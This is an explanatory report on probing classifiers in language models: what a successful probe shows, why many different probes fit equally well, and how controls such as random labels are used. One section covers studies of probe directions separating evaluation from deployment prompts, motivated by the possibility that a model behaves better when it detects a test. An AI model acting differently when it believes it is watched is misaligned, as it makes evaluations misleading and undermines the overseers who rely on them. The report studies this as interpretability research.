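# The set of successful probes and the use of controls in probing experiments

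## What a probe is and what it is taken to show

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activations. Training changes only the probe, not the network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds partway through its processing, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's grammatical structure.

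Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Researchers soon applied it to translation systems, sentence embeddings and computer vision. It appealed to them largely because these networks could do well on a task without anyone knowing what they had learned. It is not obvious what a probe's success shows. Some early researchers took it to mean that the activations were of good quality, others that the information was readable or extractable, and a few that the probe had revealed how the network does its job. The last claim is much stronger than the others. It is also harder to defend, because many different probes can predict the same property equally well from the same activations.

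### Activation vectors and the two halves of a network

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. It has a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists of numbers from those of the layer below. For an input s, the list at one layer and one position is an activation vector, written h(s). The standard version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 12 layers, and its activation vectors each contain 768 numbers.

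Grammatical number makes a convenient test case. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb agrees with the singular noun "boy", not with the nearer plural noun "keys". Researchers call a noun like "keys" an attractor. A model that reliably gives "goes" a higher probability than "go" in such sentences needs information about the subject's number in some form, and a probe can test whether a given activation vector contains that information.

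In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding divides the network in two at the point where the researcher takes the activation vector. The upstream system turns the input s into h(s), and the downstream system turns h(s) into the output. If the vector comes from layer 6 of BERT, the upstream system is everything up to layer 6 and the downstream system is everything after it. This is a simplification for models like BERT, because the later layers also receive the vectors at all the other positions in the sentence. The division makes clear that the probe and the downstream system both take h(s) as input but may use it differently.

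### Linear and multilayer probes

A probe g takes in h(s) and returns a probability for each possible label, here "singular" and "plural". The most common kind is the linear probe:

g(h(s)) = softmax(W h(s) + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b holds one constant per label. Each label's score is its row of W multiplied by the activation vector, plus its constant. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so one row of weights θ and one constant are enough. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a probe of this form on BERT. Their probe has 768 weights, and θ can be pictured as a direction in the space of activation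 vectors. The further a vector lies along that direction, the more probability the probe gives to "singular".

A multilayer probe inserts one or more hidden layers, each with a nonlinear step, between the activation vector and the scores, so it can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. If two particular coordinates of h(s) had the same sign exactly when the subject was singular, a linear probe on those two coordinates would do no better than guessing, while a small multilayer probe could learn the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible, and a multilayer probe as a test of whether a more expressive mapping can retrieve it.

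### Loss, testing and the successful probe

Researchers usually train a probe by minimising its cross-entropy loss. When each sentence has one correct label, the loss on a sentence is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives that label, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The loss is about 0.15 bits when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and about 6.6 bits at 0.01, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss.

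A flexible enough probe can achieve a low loss on its training sentences by memorising them, so researchers test it on sentences it has not seen. Harding defines a probe as successful when its average loss on a test set, disjoint from the training set, is below some threshold. The researcher chooses the threshold. The definition uses loss rather than accuracy, and a probe can have a high loss even when its accuracy is perfect. For example, a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 classifies every sentence correctly but has a loss of 0.74 bits, not far below the 1 bit it would get by guessing between two labels.

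The difficulty of the test depends on what the researcher holds out. German forms the plural in several ways. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) trained a probe for grammatical number on some classes of German noun and tested it on the others, so that a probe that had learned only one plural ending could not pass.

An early experiment on English subject-verb agreement shows the whole procedure. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a two-layer LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its internal state at each step. They ran it on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, labelled every activation vector with the number of the main verb (singular or plural), and trained a separate probe on each of ten components of the network. They then tested the probes on new sentences, grouped by whether the LSTM had preferred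 the correct or the wrong verb form. Probes on the upper layer's hidden activations averaged 90% accuracy when the LSTM had preferred the correct form and 62% when it had preferred the wrong one, against a chance level of 50%. In the lower layer the figures were 74% and 57%.

The probes do worse where the network does worse. This is suggestive, but it is only a correlation, and another result in the same paper is a reason for caution about assuming that a probe reads the activations the way the network does. When Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes only on activations at the subject, they did poorly on activations from later words, even in sentences that the LSTM got right. The network had kept the information but had apparently changed how it was encoded.

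### What a low loss guarantees

A successful probe does establish one thing with some rigour, which is that the activations carry information about the property. Let Z be the label of a randomly drawn sentence and h its activation vector. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the vector; it is 1 bit if half of the subjects are singular. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information between property and activations is the reduction:

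I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(Z|h) of each label given the vector, and that is unknown. But a probe supplies an estimate g(Z|h) of the same probability, and its expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = E[−log g(Z|h)] = H(Z|h) + E[KL(p ‖ g)]

To get this, one multiplies and divides by p(Z|h) inside the logarithm. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they match. The expected loss is therefore at least H(Z|h), and putting it in place of H(Z|h) gives a lower bound:

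I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

So if half of the subjects are singular and a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number, out of a possible 1. This guarantee depends on the mix of labels. If 90% of the subjects were singular, H(Z) would be only 0.47 bits, and a loss of 0.4 bits, which is respectable on balanced data, would guarantee only 0.07 bits. The bound can also be loose. With balanced labels, it is only 0.26 bits for the probe that always gave 0.6 to the correct label, although that probe's predictions identify every label.

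Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived the bound in this form and concluded that one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, since it gives the tightest estimate. On their view there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in the activations and a probe that learns the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, disagreed. They rearranged the same terms:

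expected loss = H(Z) − I(Z;h) + E[KL(p ‖ g)]

A loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. Both papers have the algebra right. A well-fitted probe can close the gap between its loss and H(Z|h), but it cannot push the expected loss any lower, so it cannot add information that the activations lack. The rearrangement does show that a difference in loss between probes on two different layers is ambiguous, because the probes may differ in fit, in information, or in both. Two probes on the same activations differ only in fit.

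The guarantee has two limits. It concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs, which the average over a test set only approximates, converging to it as the test set grows. A high loss also doesn't establish that the information is missing, because the probe may have been too weak to find it.

A property can be present in a model's activations simply because it was present in the input. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, if no two sentences produce the same activation vectors, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Belinkov cites studies in which probes decoded significant information from networks with random weights.

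### Decoding, use and representation

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode the property from the activations, that the network uses it, and that the network represents it. The bound above supports only the first. Belinkov describes an experiment that separates decoding from use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task, and found that probes could learn to predict it anyway.

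Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Lasri and colleagues first confirmed that a linear probe could extract nearly all of the information about a noun's number at every layer of BERT. To remove that information, they fitted a linear probe, deleted the component of each activation vector along the probe's direction θ, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the number. They then had BERT choose between the singular and plural forms of a hidden verb. Removing number at the subject's position damaged BERT's choices when done at layers up to 8 but not at later layers, even though probes could extract the number from those layers too. The choice of direction also mattered, since deleting the directions along which *verbs* encode number from the subject's activations did not hurt performance.

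Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe exploits it. They write that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that being extractable does not mean it is used. A removal that leaves the model's performance intact is harder to interpret than one that harms it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of the property or have another route to the same answer. That probably applies to the later layers in Lasri and colleagues' experiment, where they infer that the subject's grammatical number had already passed to the verb's position, mostly through other words in the sentence.

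In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation vector, and in that sense every network has representations and there is nothing to test. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, instead reserves the word for internal states that stand for something else. Harding wants the word to help explain a network's behavior, so that one can say "if the network had not represented the subject as singular, it would have chosen the wrong verb". In this report, a "representational claim" is a claim of this kind.

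Harding proposes three criteria for such claims. They apply to the whole set of activation vectors that the inputs of a task D produce, which Harding writes h(D):

- Information: h(D) bears information about the property Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it should be possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

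Harding counts Information as satisfied if and only if someone can find a successful probe, and justifies this by the bound. Use requires an intervention that makes h(s) less informative about Z, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and makes the output worse in the expected way. For example, if the intervention removes information about the subject's number, the model should become unsure whether to output "goes" or "go", and a new preference for "went" would not count.

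Harding includes misrepresentation because a representation should help to explain failures as well as successes. The LSTM is a plausible case. In sentences with an attractor where it chose the wrong verb, the accuracy of Giulianelli and colleagues' probes fell below chance just after the attractor. The probes decoded the wrong number more often than the right one, whereas one would expect accuracy near 50% if the activations had simply lost the subject's number. A drop in a probe's accuracy does not meet Harding's test, which requires that correcting the information improves the output. But Giulianelli and colleagues also used their probes to adjust the LSTM's activations after the subject, and its accuracy on agreement rose considerably. Harding treats such adjustments as approximations to the required correction, with the reservation that they rely on a single probe.

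Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks that different theories will combine differently, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The criteria are drawn from conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. Some theories, for example, deny that a network misrepresents anything when its inputs have merely shifted away from those it learned on. But Harding allows that experimenters could treat the criteria as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

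Use and Misrepresentation both refer to how the downstream system decodes the information. An activation vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. Each successful probe is one such way, and no probe inside the network shows which one the downstream system follows. An intervention that confuses one probe may leave the downstream system's own decoding intact, in which case the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network does not use the property. Researchers therefore have to ask which successful probes could plausibly stand in for the network's own decoding and which succeed only through what they themselves have learned. Control tasks with random labels are meant to expose the second kind. Researchers also have to ask what to control for when intervening, because the same vector carries information about many properties. A change aimed at grammatical number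 may disturb the sentence's syntax and spoil the output for that reason instead.

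## Why many different probes succeed on the same property

A researcher who goes from a probe's success to a claim about how the network works relies on an argument with several steps:

1. The probe predicts property Z on held-out inputs.
2. So the activations carry information about Z.
3. So the network uses that information.
4. So the network reads the information in the same way as the probe.

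The lower bound on mutual information justifies the step from 1 to 2 if the loss is low enough and there are enough test inputs. Neither of the later steps follows. The network may not use the information the probe finds. Even if it does, it may extract that information from a different part of the activation vector or with a different rule.

The last step matters most when someone wants to explain a particular error. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. A part-of-speech probe that outputs "verb" for that word's activation vector supports this explanation only if the downstream system decodes the vector as the probe does. A second probe with the same accuracy over the whole test set might output "noun" here, and the test results alone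 would give no reason to prefer either probe.

### Information that the network does not use

The gap between steps 2 and 3 is familiar from neuroscience, where researchers sometimes speak of "decoding from the retina". Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the problem using the data processing inequality from information theory. If each stage of a system computes its state only from the stage before, later stages cannot hold information about an object that earlier stages lack. So if a decoder can identify an object from activity deep in the visual system, a powerful enough decoder could also identify it from activity in the retina. This does not show that the retina recognises objects, and successful decoding from the early layers of an artificial network does not show that those layers do either.

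Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a standard result about random features to explain why probes can succeed even on networks with random weights. Each unit in an untrained network computes an arbitrary curved function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units, so it will succeed if the network is wide enough. In one simulation, they put pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the original pairs almost perfectly once the hidden layer had about 100 units.

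The effect is weaker at realistic sizes. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed for the positions of objects in an image model that has 768-dimensional activation vectors, and the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on a copy with random weights. So probes do not succeed automatically, and a comparison with random weights can show that training made a property easier to read, though not that the downstream system reads it.

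### An example with three coordinates

Both failures can occur in a very small network. Let y and z be independent properties of the input, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation vector is h = (a, b, c), with a = b = y and c = z. The downstream system outputs the sign of b. A linear probe with weight vector w predicts the sign of the score w·h.

For z, step 3 fails. The probe (0, 0, 1) predicts z perfectly, but the output does not depend on z at all.

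For y, step 3 holds and step 4 fails. The probes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) compute the scores a, b and 2a − b. All three scores equal y on every input, so all three probes are perfect. Only (0, 1, 0) reads the vector as the downstream system does. The difference appears when one sets a coordinate to zero:

| Change to h | Network's output | Score of (1, 0, 0) | Score of (0, 1, 0) | Score of (2, −1, 0) |
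| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | correct | y | y | y |
| a set to 0 | correct | 0 | y | −y |
| b set to 0 | destroyed | y | 0 | 2y |

Setting a to zero doesn't change the network's output, but the first probe can then only guess and the third is wrong on every input. Setting b to zero ruins the output, but the first and third probes are still right on every input.

This matters for experiments that use a probe to decide what to remove. Suppose a researcher deletes the component of h along the probe's weight vector, as Lasri and colleagues did with BERT. With the probe (1, 0, 0), this sets a to zero, the output survives, and the researcher concludes that the network does not use y. With (2, −1, 0), the deletion turns (y, y, z) into (0.6y, 1.2y, z). The output again survives, and the coordinate that the network reads has grown. With (0, 1, 0), the deletion destroys the output. The conclusion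 therefore depends on which of several perfect probes the researcher trained. Refitting the probe and deleting repeatedly, as Lasri and colleagues did, would solve the problem in this case, because once a is gone the next probe has to use b.

The three probes belong to an infinite family. Every weight vector of the form (t, 1 − t, 0) gives the score y because a − b is zero on every input. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 0) to the weights therefore changes no scores. The same thing happens in real activation spaces when the activation vectors do not vary along some direction, and it nearly happens when they vary very little along it.

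### How large the set of good probes is

Two weight vectors give the same scores on a dataset exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every activation vector in it. We can therefore calculate how much the weights can vary without changing any of the scores.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled examples, each with an activation vector of 4,096 coordinates. The probe has no bias term (the constant b in the earlier formula), and its score should equal a target of +1 or −1 on each example. This gives 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the solutions form a space of dimension 4,096 − 1,000 = 3,096. A bias term would add one unknown, and so one dimension. The equations have solutions for any targets, even random ones, so a perfect fit to the training data means little here.

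Most of these solutions will do badly on new inputs, because a change to the weights that preserves every training score will generally alter the score of a vector outside the training set. Testing on new examples therefore rules out many probes, but it does not leave only one. If the researcher tests on another 1,000 examples, linearly independent of each other and of the first thousand, a 2,096-dimensional space of weight vectors still fits both sets exactly.

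With ample data there is usually a single best weight vector w*, and the question is how far one can move from it without raising the loss much. The near-optimal set contains the probes whose loss is within a small margin e of the best. It is also called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) defines the set relative to a family of models, a dataset and a margin, so changing any of these changes the set.

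For linear probes and squared loss, the shape of the set follows from a short calculation. Let t be the target, and let the loss be half the average squared error:

L(w) = ½ E[(w·h − t)²]

This is a quadratic function of the weights. Choose axes along the principal directions of the activations, and let u_i be the distance that w has moved from w* along axis i. Then

L(w) = L(w*) + ½ Σ λ_i u_i²

Here λ_i is the curvature of the loss along axis i. With this definition of the loss, λ_i equals the average squared activation along that axis, which is the variance if the activations average zero. The near-optimal set contains every w for which ½ Σ λ_i u_i² is at most e. This set is an ellipsoid centred on w*, and its surface is √(2e/λ_i) from the centre along axis i.

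Suppose e is 0.01, which is small compared with the loss of 0.5 that a probe gets by always outputting zero. The weights can then move by about 0.14 along an axis where λ is 1, and by about 14 along an axis where λ is 0.0001. They can move further along the second axis because activations there have a typical size of only 0.01, so moving the weights by 14 changes a typical score by 0.14, the same as moving them by 0.14 along the first axis.

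If w* has length 1 and is perpendicular to the flat axis, a probe at either end of that axis is about 86 degrees from w*. The probes at the two ends point in almost opposite directions, about 172 degrees apart, yet both are within 0.01 of the lowest possible loss. A probe cannot be at the end of every axis at once, because displacements along all the axes share the same 0.01 margin. But a space with thousands of dimensions may have a great many flat axes, and a probe could be at the end of any one of them.

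For cross-entropy loss, the ellipsoid is an approximation that holds only near the best probe. Each input contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the probe gives to one of the two labels. Inputs on which the probe is confident therefore hardly constrain the weights. If some linear probe classifies every example correctly, there is no best weight vector, because doubling that probe's weights always lowers the loss.

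Low-variance directions can carry the property itself rather than noise. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes middle layers of several language models in which probes identified a word's language almost perfectly from the low-variance directions alone, but only at about chance level from the directions that hold 98% of the variance.

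Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, study a set closely related to the set of successful probes, all the classifiers whose error on a training set is below some threshold. They point out that the further apart the labels lie in activation space, the more classifiers can separate them and the easier the task is to learn. A large set of good probes is therefore not a sign that something is wrong with the activations, and the properties that are easiest to probe are likely to be the ones for which a single probe's weights reveal least.

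Probes with very different weights may agree on nearly all predictions. Singh and Castillo found that models predicting whether released prisoners will reoffend agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case, when they had similar accuracy but different coefficients. Such agreement is reassuring for someone who wants to use the predictions, but it hides differences that matter for understanding how a network works. Probes that agree on ordinary inputs can still give different predictions once an experimenter intervenes on the activations, as the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do.

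### Why weights do not show where a signal lies

Researchers often look at a probe's largest weights to find which parts of the activation vector hold the property. This can mislead them even when only one probe is perfect. Let h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is 1 or −1 and n is noise independent of y. The probe (1, −1) is perfect because h₁ − h₂ = y. Its two weights are the same size, although h₂ alone carries no information about y. If n is standard normal, the sign of h₁ alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and the weight on h₂ raises this to 100% by cancelling the noise.

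The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). There, y is a brain signal, n might be a heartbeat, and a surgeon who reads a classifier's weights as a map might cut in the wrong place. The paper also includes a case in which the class averages differ in only one coordinate, but the best linear classifier gives twice as much weight to another coordinate.

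Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each coordinate. A filter has to amplify the signal and also suppress everything else, and one cannot tell from a single weight which job it is doing. For a single linear probe, the pattern is easy to compute:

pattern ∝ Cov(h, w·h) = Σw

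Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the pattern is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score. For the probe (1, −1), the score is y, which has a covariance of 1 with h₁ and 0 with h₂. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in h₁.

They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurement channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two standard penalties on the weights raised the correlation to 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers also put large weights on a group of channels that contained only a distracting signal, consistently enough across datasets to pass a significance test.

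The geometry above helps explain why patterns are much more stable than weights. A pattern depends on the probe only through the probe's scores. Moving the weights by 14 along an axis with variance 0.0001 moves the pattern by only 0.0014. Near-optimal probes that point in very different directions can therefore have almost the same pattern.

This distinction also matters in practice for language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use Haufe and colleagues' formula to show that the pattern for an ideal linear discriminant is the difference between the two classes' average activation vectors. They also searched for the best direction to add to the activations to change a model's output. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, that direction was closer to the difference between the averages than the best probe was.

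But a pattern does not identify what the network reads either. In the three-coordinate example, every perfect probe has the score y and the pattern (1, 1, 0). The pattern correctly shows that a and b both contain y, but it does not show that the downstream system reads only b.

### Direction, form and property

The examples so far concern the direction of a linear probe. With the family of functions and the property fixed, many weight vectors do equally well. Researchers see this in practice when they change the fitting method. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports three distinct directions from three ways of fitting a linear probe to the same distinction.

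The **form** of the function is also open. In the three-coordinate example, any function that one can write as

g(h) = b + k(h)(a − b)

equals y on every input, because a − b is always zero. If k is a constant, g is one of the linear probes: k = 1 gives (1, 0, 0) and k = 2 gives (2, −1, 0). But k can be any function at all. With k = (1 + c)/2, the rule is to read a when z is +1 and b when z is −1. This is a nonlinear rule that depends on an unrelated property, and it is exactly as accurate as the others. Zhou and Srikumar make the same point with a drawing of two straight lines and one curve that all separate the same two groups of points.

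A linear probe's success is therefore not evidence that the downstream system is linear. Many neuroscientists use only linear decoders because they think these best model how the next brain region reads a signal. Ivanova and colleagues object that computations in a neuron's dendrites are often nonlinear, as are the vast majority of transformations between layers in language models.

A linear probe's success does not show that the activations have a simple linear arrangement. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, linear probes recovered the two input numbers almost perfectly from both an untrained network and one trained with a weight penalty to report them. When they plotted the activations against the recovered numbers and one further direction, the trained network's activations lay on a flat plane and the untrained network's on a saddle. A downstream system could use that curvature,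 which the linear probe ignores.

Finally, it may be unclear which **property** the probe detects. Suppose that in every sentence of a dataset the subject is also the first noun. The number of the subject and the number of the first noun then give the same labels, so a probe trained to predict one also predicts the other. Only sentences in which the two differ can separate them, such as "Behind the trees the boy waits", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. An imperfect correlation can also mislead. If z agreed with y on 95% of inputs, the probe (0, 0, 1) would predict y with 95% accuracy, even though the coordinate it reads holds only z.

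Something like this probably happened with probes for truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions of those statements and on other negated ones. They had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in slightly more general contexts.

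Computing a pattern does not help here. Haufe and colleagues note that when two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also highlights the places where the other occurs. They add that no analysis of the data can determine whether two processes occur together because of how the brain works or how the experimenter chose the stimuli.

This ambiguity affects how one should describe step 2, but not whether it is true. The activations in the truth experiments carried information about truth, in the sense that someone who knew the activations could predict the labels on similar statements. But they may have done so only by carrying information about something else. The description can also depend on the downstream system. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where activity directly indicates patterns of light on the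 retina but the brain processes it as information about objects. Failure is less ambiguous, because if every probe researchers try fails, that is strong but defeasible evidence that the activations carry information about neither the property nor its correlate.

### Whether held-out accuracy or regularisation settles the matter

One reply is that researchers already guard against this by testing probes on new inputs and penalising large weights, which should leave only the probes that detect something real.

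Testing on new inputs eliminates probes that have memorised chance patterns in the training set. It can also separate correlated properties if the new inputs break the correlation, as the German nouns in *Tabula nearly rasa* were meant to do. But the probes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) give the same score on every input for which a = b. If the upstream system always produces activations with a = b, no test set can distinguish these probes, and doing so requires changing the activations directly.

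Choosing the most accurate probe would not solve this either, because the network itself may not extract the property very accurately. In the earlier example, where h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, suppose that the downstream system outputs the sign of h₁. With noise of standard deviation 1, the network gets y right 84% of the time. The probe (1, 0) matches the network on every input, including its mistakes, so its accuracy is also 84%. The probe (1, −1) is 100% accurate, so a researcher who ranks probes by held-out accuracy will prefer it, even though it does not describe what the network computes.

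Regularisation, which adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, usually picks out one probe, but the choice reflects the penalty. In the three-coordinate example, the perfect probe with the smallest sum of squared weights is (½, ½, 0), which splits its weight evenly between the copy that the network reads and the one that it ignores. If the network stored the first copy on a larger scale, with a = 10y, the same penalty would choose a probe that gets 99% of its score from a, even though the downstream system would still be reading b. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead doesn't pick out a single probe in the original example, since every probe (t, 1 − t, 0) with t between 0 and 1 has the same sum.

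The strength of the penalty matters as well as its type. Sadeghi and Becker work with a family of directions proportional to

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is now the strength of the regularisation. For h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where the noise n has variance 1, the formula gives a direction close to (1, −1) when λ is tiny, (2, −1) when λ is 1, and close to (1, 0) when λ is very large. Held-out accuracy falls from 100% to 98% to 84% across these three settings, so choosing λ by accuracy would favour a small value here, regardless of what the downstream system does.

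Haufe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about penalties that push most weights to zero. A filter with few nonzero weights may extract a signal spread over many coordinates, and a filter with many may extract a signal present in only one. They still recommend regularisation when data are scarce, because it helps the classifier extract the signal accurately, but this is a claim about prediction. Ivanova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that one can speculate that simpler probes are more likely to find what the network uses, but that nobody had shown this systematically.

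A better argument for preferring small weights comes from how the network was trained. A downstream system needs large weights to read a signal from a direction with little variance, so if training penalised large weights, it would have discouraged such readings. Kutluozen and colleagues found some support for this in networks they trained to report two numbers. The numbers accounted linearly for 99% of the variance in the activations with a penalty on the weights and 78% without it, although linear probes did equally well in both cases. This may justify ruling out probes with very large weights, such as (200, −199, 0), as models of what a network does. But a preference for small weights will not single out the right probe, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have equally small weights, and (½, ½, 0) has smaller ones but is not how the network reads y.

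## How far successful probes differ in trained models

The three-coordinate network is artificial, and a researcher might have much less choice of probe in a trained model. Directions fitted to the same model can be almost identical when the researcher resamples the training examples, but very different when the researcher rewrites the prompts or changes the fitting method.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

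If a language model behaved better whenever its input looked like a test, the test results would be misleading. Several groups have therefore looked for a direction in activation space that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They usually take the average activation vector on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary deployment. But many prompts announce an evaluation, and this method includes no rule for choosing among them.

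In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, paired them in all 36 ways, and placed the same task texts inside each. One evaluation framing describes human supervisors watching the session. One deployment framing describes an unrecorded private chat, and another describes an agent halfway through a job. Each pair, or wrapper, gave a direction at every layer of ten open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

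Two directions built from the same wrapper, on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Directions from different wrappers had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all wrappers, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Directions from the same wrapper agreed so closely partly because the task text is the same on both sides of the subtraction. On another group's prompts, which vary more in form, directions from two halves had a cosine of 0.93.

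The differences between wrappers probably arise because each wrapper defines a slightly different property. Supervised trials, for example, differ from private chats in formality and audience as well as in whether anyone is evaluating the model. Flat directions of the loss cannot explain the differences, because a difference of averages is computed without minimising a loss. The ambiguity is therefore mainly about which property the direction detects.

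The different directions also gave different predictions. Noël scored them on 400 prompts from an existing benchmark, each labelled as testing or deployment. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. The reported score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the supervision framing scored 0.217 when paired with the agent framing and 0.130 when paired with a framing about a production service.

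The choice of wrapper was enough to reverse a conclusion about how score changes with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 wrappers giving a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results lie within this range. A correlation over four models is usually weak evidence, but the wrappers' slopes were fairly repeatable. When Noël estimated them on separate halves of the test prompts, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. Two other model families also produced both signs.

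However, these probes are weak. Scores of 0.13 to 0.25 correspond to AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, and many of the probes would fail a demanding threshold for success. Noël also used two controls to test how well a direction would score if it contained no information about evaluation.

The first control randomises labels, in the spirit of the control tasks discussed later. Noël applied it to another group's published directions, which came from 204 pairs of prompts. If a_i and b_i are the activation vectors for the two members of pair i, the control direction is

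d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the prompts and the method and destroys only the meaning of the labels. The second control randomises the direction itself. It uses random vectors that change from one layer to the next about as smoothly as the real directions do.

Control directions, made with randomised labels, reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. With one format, only one model's published score was at least two standard deviations above its control. With the other, two different models' scores were, so no model met this threshold with both formats. The test prompts are a large part of the problem, because the "testing" prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are mostly requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, and almost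 any direction that picks up this difference will score fairly well.

The two controls gave indistinguishable results on the published directions but not on Noël's own. Noël's directions scored below the random-vector control in six of seven models, but below the random-label control in only three. Noël's explanation is that the random vectors at different layers become dissimilar more quickly as the layers get farther apart, so choosing the best layer gives them more independent chances of a high score. For this reason, Noël treats the random-label control as the main one. These results don't show that models lack information about whether someone is evaluating them, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

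### One accurate probe, two arrangements of the activations

Noël compared several directions, whereas Kutluozen and colleagues ask what else the activations contain besides what a single accurate probe reads. In a "linear world model", like the flat plane in their simulation, the activation vector is close to a weighted sum of the properties of interest. In a "kernel machine", like the saddle, most of the variation in the activations comes from other functions of the input, many of them nonlinear.

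They propose three tests to tell these apart. The first, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the properties. The result, R²_rev, is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the properties explains. Suppose k independent properties, each with variance 1, occupy k coordinates, and M other coordinates contain unrelated variation with variance s². Then

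R²_rev = k / (k + s²M)

With two properties, 98 other coordinates and s = 1, this is 0.02, even though an ordinary linear probe recovers both properties perfectly. The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the directions in which the activations vary most are themselves linear functions of the properties. The third test checks whether a probe trained on one kind of input still works on another.

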